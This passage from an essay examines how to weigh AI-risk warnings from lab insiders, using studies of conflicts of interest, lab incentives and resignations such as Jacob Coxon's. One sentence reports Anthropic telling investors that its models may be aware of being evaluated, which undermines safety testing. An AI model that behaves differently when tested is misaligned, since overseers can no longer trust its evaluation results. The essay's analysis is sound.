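Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the evaluators seem able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the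 relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, argues that an inquiry isn't independent if the company has the final say on much of what the evaluators examine.

That criticism is fair, but one of Apollo's terms can make OpenAI's silence informative. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms the information. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI would have little reason not to confirm information that was true and harmless, so a refusal comes close to the kind of silence that Milgrom and Roberts had in mind. Outsiders should treat it with suspicion unless OpenAI can point to a security reason.

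The most informative outside report so far came from a separate project by METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed its staff. METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* described disagreements within METR's team and redactions by Anthropic that kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of the conclusions matched his own. An outsider who wants to know how soon much more capable models may arrive can now use METR's figure without trusting anyone who owns Anthropic shares, although she still can't check it herself.

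Evaluators also need companies to invite them back. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had disclosed any redactions that mattered to their conclusions. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings.

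## Which way money and position push what insiders say

Wijk and colleagues noticed what was swaying their drafting, but most people seem to notice only a small part of such an influence. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process moral seduction and use it to explain why professionals often don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

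### How a stake bends an honest judgment

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, had 112 people negotiate the sale of a company, all with the same information. Half played buyers and sellers, and the other half each advised one of them. The advisers also gave the experimenters a valuation that their clients never saw. The experimenters told them to be impartial and offered them an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of eight professors had settled on. The sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

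The advisers knew that their role had affected them, but they underestimated how much. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's. In a second version of the experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25% were.

The advisers' private valuations did not differ significantly with how they were paid. Some got a flat fee, some got more if their client struck a better deal, and some hoped the client would reward them with further business. Even those on a flat fee favored the client, though they gained nothing by it. The experiment had only 56 advisers, in six groups, and a few dollars at stake, so it could easily have missed an effect of money. But it does suggest that being on somebody's side is enough to bias a sincere judgment, and a lab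 researcher who sold all her shares would still be on her lab's side.

Professional training doesn't remove the effect. Moore and colleagues also gave about 130 auditors from a large accounting firm five sets of borderline accounts. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved 29% of them, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The gap appeared even though the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which gave the auditors a fairly clear hint about the study's purpose.

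Medical research provides evidence from outside AI on how funding relates to findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., Cochrane, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. So if 50 out of 100 other studies reached a favorable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 company-funded ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second.

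The company-funded studies did as well as the others on the usual measures of quality, and better on blinding (hiding from people which treatment each patient gets), so checking their methods would not have exposed the bias. But their conclusions matched their own results less often than the others' did. Some of the bias apparently got in when researchers explained what they had found. A lab's safety report could likewise describe a well-run test but summarize the results too favorably.

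The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in full. Students guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds, with advice from other students who had examined the jars closely. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested an average of $16.48, and those who earned more when it was high suggested $20.16. When their advice came with a note disclosing that they earned more for high guesses, the average suggestion rose to $24.16.

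After reading the note, the guessers discounted the advice by less than $2.50 more, but the advice had gone up by $4, and their average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69. Cain suggests that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned the listener, and that they also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. The person who deferred to AI experts "at a discount" worried that experts would exaggerate to offset it.

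The coin experiment was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using real houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those paid for high guesses suggested $236,000 if their incentive was secret and $255,000 if they had to disclose it.

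Other researchers have since found that disclosure helps when advisers have reputations to protect or listeners can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that advisers in those experiments knew the right answer almost exactly, so anyone who exaggerated was plainly lying. Doctors with a conflict of interest usually believe their own advice. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but his point fits AI forecasts well, because nobody can show that an estimate of 10% is a lie. If a lab employee mentions her shares before reassuring the public, her listeners will probably still discount what she says too little.

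None of these studies tested AI researchers, and the people in them were judging questions whose answers are better known than the risk of extinction. The studies make it likely that having money or position at stake biases what lab staff sincerely believe, but we can't tell from them in which direction.

### Does fear sell?

People who call the warnings marketing can point to several ways a lab might gain from them. Warning that a model could kill everyone implies that it is powerful, and customers pay for powerful models. Quartz described an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 as partly a "positioning statement". Amodei used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times in the essay, and it would also work in advertising. The warnings might also frighten legislators into writing rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Anthropic's researchers issued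 their September warnings shortly before the company tried to sell shares.

On the other hand, a government that believes the warnings may ban the product, and anyone suing the company can quote them in court. If fear sold AI, we would expect the heads of other technology companies to use it too. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Huang once compared AI to a microwave oven. A journalist who collected such remarks in 2024 found that Elon Musk was the only serving head of a giant technology company who had explicitly called AI a threat to humanity's existence.

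This rebuttal is good but incomplete, because Microsoft and Amazon had plenty to sell before AI. A new lab with no products may need the attention that alarm brings more than they do. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, after ChatGPT had made the company famous, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." A cynic would say he used fear to raise money and dropped it when it became inconvenient, but his fear may have been sincere and faded as he learned more or came to have more to lose. In each case, a large and successful lab has less use for alarm than a new one.

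In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have set binding safety rules for the most advanced models. Their opposition is evidence against the idea that labs want regulation to keep out competitors.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is a much clearer case of someone whose interests favor reassurance. In 2016 an interviewer asked him whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". According to journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg had met Musk in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. Someone with that motive would call the fears hysterical whether or not they were, so his answer is very weak evidence.

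Zuckerberg later said that nothing he knew of in the field for the next year was close to being an existential risk. His interests hadn't changed, but this claim deserves more weight because it was about systems he was in a position to know about and covered a period short enough for people to check.

### What Anthropic has asked for

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei urged the industry to "pace the frontier". This looks like a statement against his own commercial interest, because Anthropic makes its money by building better models and he was proposing to build them more slowly. Altman quickly agreed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. So did Musk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

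If Amodei had been trying to gain an advantage over his rivals, we would expect them to have objected, so their agreement is weak evidence that he wasn't. But they gave up nothing by agreeing, and Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models in the same month. A slowdown that binds everyone also hurts each company much less than slowing down alone, since nobody loses customers to a faster rival. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing the frontier was "don't speed up a lot". He said that anyone doing something very dangerous should simply slow down, and that the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate first.

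Irving's criticism shows why the essay is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei would have given up far more by slowing Anthropic down without waiting for anyone else. His not doing so doesn't prove he was insincere, because he may think that if a careful company drops out of the race, it leaves the race to careless ones. But that belief also suits a company that would rather stay in, and the advisers in the E-Settle experiment could not have told how much such an interest had influenced them.

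Anthropic's lobbying raises a similar doubt. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants more people to hold AI companies to account, criticized a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating privately. Under the leaked text, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it. Wiblin says it is unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would be enough to get an order.

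The draft would also have stopped states from requiring labs to publish safety plans, accept independent evaluations or report incidents. It listed the power to halt a dangerous model among those states would lose, but a drafting gap meant they would have kept it.

Wiblin finds this odd from a company whose chief executive talks of a 25% risk. The innocent explanation he offers is that some people in the Trump administration are hostile to Anthropic and might use broad powers to extract political concessions from it. He thinks leaving more power with the states would have addressed that danger. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and blamed communication. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws, though Wiblin saw no sign that states would be able to halt a model.

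This bill would have made Anthropic's reckless competitors hard to stop too, which fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic was spreading fear to win rules that would hurt its competitors. It looks more like the work of a company that doesn't want anybody to stop it, so outsiders should be wary when Anthropic says which rules would be adequate. The bill gives much less reason to doubt Amodei's 25% figure.

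### What Anthropic told investors

A draft of Anthropic's share prospectus leaked in September, and the company filed the public version in October. In both, it told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that about 80 of the draft's 261 pages covered risks and 48 described the business. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the public version was 335 pages long.

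A company's warning to investors about extinction is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. American securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and investors who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out. Listing one more risk does a company little harm by comparison, so lawyers have a reason to include remote ones. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's lawyers might have wanted a sentence about extinction even if nobody at the company was worried about it. The law doesn't explain everything, since SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed its shares under the same law in June, spent only about 38 of 277 pages on risks, though a page count is a poor measure of how worried anyone is.

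Anthropic said that its models may be aware of its evaluations, and that this creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Legal caution may explain part of this admission too, but the admission tells outsiders more because it describes a problem the company can observe for itself and casts doubt on every reassuring test result Anthropic publishes.

The prospectus is also a fair test of whether fear sells, since it was written for people Anthropic hoped would buy shares. If fear raised the share price, the company should have emphasized the danger. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company instead mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling its models as ordinary ones, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal business. thezvi plainly thinks the danger is greater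 than that, and so may be a harsh judge. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher, evidently didn't see such risks as a reason to buy. He told the Los Angeles Times that "model misbehavior" gave small investors every reason to question whether Anthropic could keep growing.

But Anthropic also used the filing to suggest that it was best placed to deal with the risks, as Hindustan Times noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. As with Harris's confession, the damaging admission doesn't make the self-serving claim any more credible.

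Anthropic's statements to different audiences are sometimes hard to reconcile. Wiblin quotes Amodei's September warning that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors that recursive self-improvement was central to its business plan and that it would lose to its rivals without it. Outsiders trying to predict what the company will do should probably rely more on what it told investors, because investors can sue if it misled them.

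### Executives, safety researchers and engineers

Executives' incentives change with the audience. They may need to calm investors and regulators, but many lab employees are worried, and Wiblin thinks companies fear that their staff will see them as "the bad guys" and become harder to keep. Executives at such companies therefore have a reason to sound worried in front of staff and recruits.

A safety researcher's career depends on the danger being real and on research being able to reduce it, because few companies would pay a team to work on a hopeless problem. This might push researchers' estimates of the risk towards a middle figure such as 10%, rather than 0.1% or 95%. That is only a guess, and many safety researchers took the job because they were already worried. They also have a stake in believing that their own safeguards work, so the same person could be biased towards alarm about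 AI in general and towards calm about the model she has just tested. Many also enjoy building and studying models, and would have to stop if governments imposed a long halt. One critic suspects this is why so many conclude that the best way to make AI safe is to do more of that research.

Engineers who build the models have the clearest incentive to avoid raising alarms, because they have both shares and their standing at work to protect. In videos collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, current and former researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind insist that their fears are sincere and say the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. If they are right about whom the labs celebrate, a warning from an engineer on a product team is more surprising than one from a safety researcher and should usually carry more weight. The engineer may know less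 about the danger, though, which reduces the difference.

A safety researcher at DeepMind has argued that outsiders should be more skeptical of senior leaders' motives than of safety staff's, because leaders have messier incentives and are less free to say what they think. That seems right, though the researcher belongs to the group the argument favors.

### What staff say about their own shares

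Lab employees disagree about whether their shares influence them. One Anthropic employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, wrote in an online discussion that holding shares hardly affected their decisions. The employee couldn't remember ever thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money.

The employee also argued that, even without owning any shares, they would have wanted Anthropic to do well because many colleagues planned to donate to similar causes. This is an odd defense, since it plays down a small conflict of interest by pointing to a much larger one. Anthropic matches some of these donations, adding up to three dollars for every dollar that early employees give. Someone who hopes to fund a lot of good work with that money has a strong motive to believe that the company should carry on.

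Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences their choices. The employee agreed and admitted to many biases, but thought that friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job mattered far more than shares. The employee thought even living in or near San Francisco had at least ten times the effect of shares. The E-Settle experiment gives both of them some support. As the employee would expect, the advisers' private valuations depended more on whose side they were on than on how they were paid, but the advisers were bad at judging their own bias. The experiment can't show what happens when the shares are worth millions of dollars.

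A newer employee, who had joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, took the conflict more seriously. They wrote that deciding in favor of safety could cost people with shares a lot of money, and that this might bias their judgment or tempt them to put their own interests first. They planned to accept the shares anyway, at least for now, partly to donate and partly for security, freedom and family. They also planned to keep their spending low enough that they could afford to leave, and to reconsider if their role or influence changed. Refusing the shares wouldn't have removed the conflict, since people can also fear losing a salary.

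Another participant in the discussion pointed out that owning shares can make an employee's warning more persuasive inside a company. If she asks colleagues to delay a launch, she can say that she will lose money along with them. This argument works badly outside the company, because the public can't easily tell what helps the business, and many people assume that talk of extinction helps it.

### When the direction is unclear

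Outsiders often can't tell whether money or position has influenced what an insider says, but it helps to compare what she tells audiences who want to hear different things. If a researcher gives the same risk estimate to investors as to a conference of worried colleagues, she probably isn't adjusting it to please either group. This consistency isn't evidence against sincere bias, though, because that would affect what she tells both groups.

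Outsiders can also ask how large the bias would have to be to justify largely dismissing an insider's estimate. In the E-Settle experiment, the sellers' advisers were about 26% above the panel's valuation, and the buyers' advisers about 30% below it. If Hubinger's position biased his 10% estimate by similar proportions, a neutral person with the same evidence would have said between about 8% and 14%. The real bias could be much larger, since a company's accounts limit how far its valuation can stray, and nothing comparable limits an estimate of extinction risk. But cutting his estimate to 0.1% because of his job assumes a hundredfold distortion, far more than these studies found. Cutting it that far would require some other reason, such as doubt that he can forecast extinction at all.

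The listener should also check whether the direction of the speaker's bias affects her decision. On the invented numbers used earlier, someone who puts the risk at 5% and then hears a warning should raise her estimate to about 30% if the speaker's interests favor reassurance, 7% if they favor alarm, and just under 10% if the two are equally likely. A precaution worth taking whenever the risk is above 6% is justified in all three cases, so she doesn't need to argue about the speaker's motives. A precaution that needs a risk above 20% is justified only in the first case. Before supporting that one, she should ask the speaker for something she can check, such as a test result or an internal record, because she is unlikely to settle what his motives are.

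## What resignations and forgone shares show

An outsider who can't determine an insider's motives can still look at what the insider gave up to speak. An act is a costly signal if someone who didn't believe the claim would be unlikely to take it. Suppose your neighbor says the river is going to flood your street. If he sells his house at a loss and moves uphill, you stop wondering whether he believes it, though you may still doubt his knowledge of rivers.

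Resigning and giving up shares is evidence of sincere belief only if it is harder for someone who is pretending than for someone who believes the warning. Resigning over extinction risk meets this condition fairly well, because shares that pay out in a few years are worth less to someone who thinks everybody may be dead by then. But giving them up is also easier for someone who is already rich or was about to leave anyway.

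Even a strong signal of sincerity may say little about the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of insiders would sincerely warn the public if the danger is real, and 20% would if it isn't. Another 10% would warn without believing it in either case. An outsider who starts at 20% and hears a warning should raise her estimate of the danger to 29%, and should think it about 71% likely that the speaker is sincere. Now suppose he also gives up a fortune, which 30% of the sincere would do but only 1% of the pretenders. The likelihood ratio for the warning and the sacrifice together is

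(0.40 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 2

She can now be about 99% sure he means it, but her estimate of the danger rises only to 33%. A bigger sacrifice would barely raise it further, because sincere insiders are only twice as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't. To raise her estimate much further, she would need a reason to think his judgment of the danger is reliable.

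### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left the company in 2024. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, and so risked losing shares he had already earned. AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, puts the value of the shares at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's wealth at the time. His willingness to risk that much is strong evidence that his opinion was sincere.

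Other departing employees had signed such agreements. According to an online post cited by AIWI, the agreements bound more than 500 former employees for life, under threat of losing their shares. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. The company also said it was removing some of the harsher language, and it set up a hotline for anonymous concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Altman's promise doesn't weaken the signal from Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, which depends on how much he thought he might lose at the time.

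In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organize an open letter from eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's reporter was sympathetic but thought the charges lacked substance. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times article about the letter was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

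The signatories had a reasonable excuse for being vague, because people who have promised to keep secrets can't easily disclose them. An outsider therefore shouldn't conclude from their vagueness that they had nothing to tell, or that they were withholding something dreadful. The best-supported fact from Kokotajlo's case concerned the agreements themselves, which he knew about first-hand, journalists could check, and OpenAI changed. His sacrifice showed how much he valued being free to criticize OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was, and no evidence of whether he was right.

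### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, mostly on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. The Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes his accusation that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

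In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff must stay for six before their shares vest, or become theirs. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) quoted a critic who claimed to have proof that Coxon had spent less than two months at Anthropic. If that unverified claim is true, he knew even less about Anthropic than he said and was further from owning any of its shares.

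Coxon's timing is decent evidence that he was sincere, because anybody who wanted to profit from frightening people about Anthropic's models would have waited two more months, especially with a stock market listing so close. It is weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's refusal, because giving up shares you have never owned is easier than risking most of your family's savings, and Axios gave no figure for what Coxon lost. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports him saying the money barely figured in his decision.

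His OpenAI shares could have given him a motive to raise alarm if fear of AI makes the company more valuable. But two of his statements seem unlikely to raise its share price. In the same posts, he said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and he later floated a temporary ban on making models more capable.

The dispute over who helped Coxon is harder to settle. On 24 September Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with him on media appearances. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, Pirate Wires had spoken to two people familiar with the matter and seen an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. That same day Bret Baier of Fox News had asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on his "whistleblowing and coming out".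 Coxon answered, "Not at all."

Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile account on a conservative site. He said he had not worked with any organization to promote his announcement before he posted it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. The email doesn't contradict this, because it dates from the day after the post. RedState also repeats a claim that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with the announcement. If so, somebody at the firm probably knew about the announcement beforehand. But Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports Coxon as saying that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. The firm could have heard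 about his plans that way without working for him.

If Pirate Wires is right, a firm was booking Coxon's interviews that day, which is still hard to reconcile with "not at all." Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions. Its report doesn't show that the firm wrote his posts, that anyone paid him, or that he made up his fears. A person who sincerely thought everyone might die would want help reaching the public, so using a publicist is very weak evidence that he was pretending. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who considers the whole affair a media operation by an ideological network, still calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt" in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026).

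Coxon's answer to Baier matters more for his reliability as a witness. He knew who was helping him and seems to have given a misleading answer, so outsiders should look for confirmation of anything only he can vouch for.

### What to ask about a leaver

A listener should start with what the speaker gave up, because resignations involve very different sacrifices. Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google in May 2023. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. Axios noted that people who had left earlier, particularly from Google, had done so after years of work and presumably kept their shares. Hinton's departure is therefore weak evidence of his conviction. It is still useful because he no longer had an employer to protect. He also had a legacy to lose, having helped invent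 the technology he was warning about.

Threatening to resign can serve a person's financial interests. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of the staff threatened to quit unless he came back. Platformer pointed out that the company's commercial prospects under him made the staff's shares worth millions of dollars.

What someone gains by resigning counts against what he gives up, but it weakens the signal only if he expected it. Coxon's posts drew more than 170 million views, and he had a Wikipedia article by the next day. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, reported that Coxon was thinking of becoming an independent commentator or working for an auditing agency, and remarked that he surely had more choices than a week earlier. Fame and job offers can tempt someone who doesn't care about money, but Coxon had little reason to expect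 so much. William Saunders, who left OpenAI, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had lost faith in the company. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". Neither drew anything like the same attention, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive beforehand, so he clearly hoped people would notice, but he said the scale of the response surprised him.

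People who leave don't always benefit later, either. AIWI followed six named whistleblowers from AI and other technology companies. Three had founded organizations that work on AI accountability. Another, who had reported safety problems at Tesla, had won two legal cases and about £10,000 but was still out of work.

Listeners should also ask what new facts the speaker has offered. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, asked this about Coxon on a podcast. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that takes Sacks's side, observed that Coxon had produced no memo or data and revealed no hidden incident. When WIRED asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." The criticism is largely fair, though Coxon says he is not a whistleblower and was only repeating in public what researchers discuss in private.

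According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound more sensible in the press than in private, where he has heard them express fear. He also said colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". An inside researcher is well placed to hear such things, and if he is right, outsiders who rely on executives' public statements are underestimating how worried those executives are. That would be new evidence about what insiders believe, but not about how a superintelligence would behave.

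Coxon said "No, not yet" about whether he had seen Anthropic compromise on safety. This may be the most credible thing he said about the company, because he had just denounced it and the admission weakened his own case. He similarly told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. Listeners who trust Coxon because he gave up his shares should trust these reassurances too, allowing for how little of Anthropic he had time to see.

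AIWI also collected sixteen cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders spoke to journalists anonymously. These insiders made no visible sacrifice, but AIWI considers their concerns, if anything, more specific. In one case from April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. An outsider can ask OpenAI about dates and version numbers, a kind of check that isn't possible for Coxon's forecast, however much he gave up.

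Some colleagues with the same access agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who has seen more of Anthropic's safety work than Coxon, replied that "Jacob is correct here". Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August, later wrote that "we may not survive this". These responses make it very likely that Coxon described his colleagues' fears accurately. But Hubinger stayed, which shows that people with similar fears and access can make different choices. Coxon's resignation therefore reflects his view of what a worried person should do, as well as his view of the risk.

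It also helps to know when the speaker became worried. Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school, and Townhall reported that he received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation concerned with the long-term future. If he was already afraid before he joined a lab, his fear is weak evidence about what people see inside one. But Hindustan Times's account suggests that his views shifted. A former OpenAI colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. He kept working on pretraining after a friend argued that it could be dangerous, because he assumed governments would slow things down if necessary. He then saw models improve at mathematics much faster than he had expected. That shift is better evidence than any fear he had before joining, although outsiders could see much of the same progress.

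### The people who stay

Most lab employees don't resign, but this doesn't show that they think the risk is small. An employee may also stay because she thinks it is large and that she can reduce it. Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build the technology themselves. Nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed July's open letter, according to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, and some of the people who voice fear in Palisade's videos still work at the labs.

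Others stay for the pay, the colleagues and the interesting work. Anthropic tries to screen for motives. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company's culture interview includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price, and that Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. A candidate can easily guess the right answer and give it without sacrificing anything. Both a devoted safety researcher and a cynic would stay in a well-paid job, so staying hardly helps to tell them apart.

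Researchers who are content to stay also get much less attention than those who resign, because a resignation gives reporters an event to write about. Frightening claims spread further as well. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that people had been giving warnings for years with little effect, and that Coxon's caught on because this summer's incidents had made the public more receptive. If he is right, the size of the reaction reflects the public's mood, not the quality of Coxon's evidence.

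If AI labs employ enough people, somebody will resign in alarm whether or not the danger is real. Suppose the labs employ 5,000 researchers, and that even in a safe world one in a thousand would quit each year with a public warning. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing from hearing that one person has quit. She can learn more from how many quit. She would expect about five a year in the safe world, and about 25 in a dangerous one if danger made researchers five times as likely to quit. But nobody knows the true rates, which also depend on how many researchers have made enough money to leave and how many have signed agreements that keep them quiet.

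An insider who thinks catastrophe is unlikely has few ways to show that she means it. She has no reason to resign in protest. She can keep her shares, but a colleague who fears catastrophe might keep his too, because the money from selling them would be useless to him if AI killed everyone.

She could offer a colleague $1,000 now in exchange for a larger sum in 2036 if people are still alive. Leaving interest aside, a colleague who puts the risk at 10% should be willing to pay back up to $1,111, because he thinks there is only a 90% chance he will have to pay. She would be risking $1,000 to make at most $111 over ten years, which wouldn't convince anyone who knew what her shares were worth.

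An insider who thinks catastrophic risk is low could give up her shares, leave the industry and keep saying so. That would be a strong signal that she is sincere, but someone who is happy in her job has no reason to do it. Outsiders therefore shouldn't take the lack of such a sacrifice as a sign of insincerity. She can do more to persuade people by letting outside evaluators examine the models and records that convinced her.

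## How much agreement among insiders counts

Coxon was one of several insiders who raised the alarm in September 2026. Two days after he announced his resignation, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected warnings from nine AI experts and reported that he had prompted many others at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak up. More than a thousand lab employees had already signed July's open letter. Even so many informed people could all be wrong.

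Insiders can agree and still all be wrong if they share a source of error. If twelve villagers tell you the mountain road is open, and each of them drove along it this morning, you can set off. But if they all heard it from the same postman, you have only one report, from someone you haven't met.

Coxon's post explains why many people spoke in the same week, but they could have reached their opinions separately over many years, so the timing doesn't show that they all relied on the same source. An outsider needs to know how likely they are to be wrong for the same reasons.

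### Counting voices that overlap

Suppose n people estimate the same thing and each is off by some amount. Let r be the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if everybody makes the same error. Averaging the estimates cancels out the errors people make separately but not the ones they share. If each person's error has variance σ², the error of the average has variance

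σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the largest recent survey on this question, 1,489 researchers gave an estimate. If the average correlation between the errors in their estimates (r) is 0.1, together they provide about as much information as 10 independent estimates. Twelve estimates with an r of 0.3 provide about as much as 3 independent ones. The equivalent number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/r, so at an r of 0.1, adding more respondents would never raise it above 10.

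Nobody knows r, the correlation between people's errors, for estimates of AI catastrophe, because calculating the errors requires knowing the right answer. If r were 0.01, the 1,489 researchers' estimates would be worth about 94 independent ones, and if r were 0.5, they would be worth only 2.

Researchers can disagree widely about the risk and still share a bias. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concluded from the wide range of estimates that "the field can't agree on anything". That range shows that researchers don't all make exactly the same error, but they would disagree just as widely if a shared habit of thought had doubled or halved everyone's estimate.

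### Where shared errors come from

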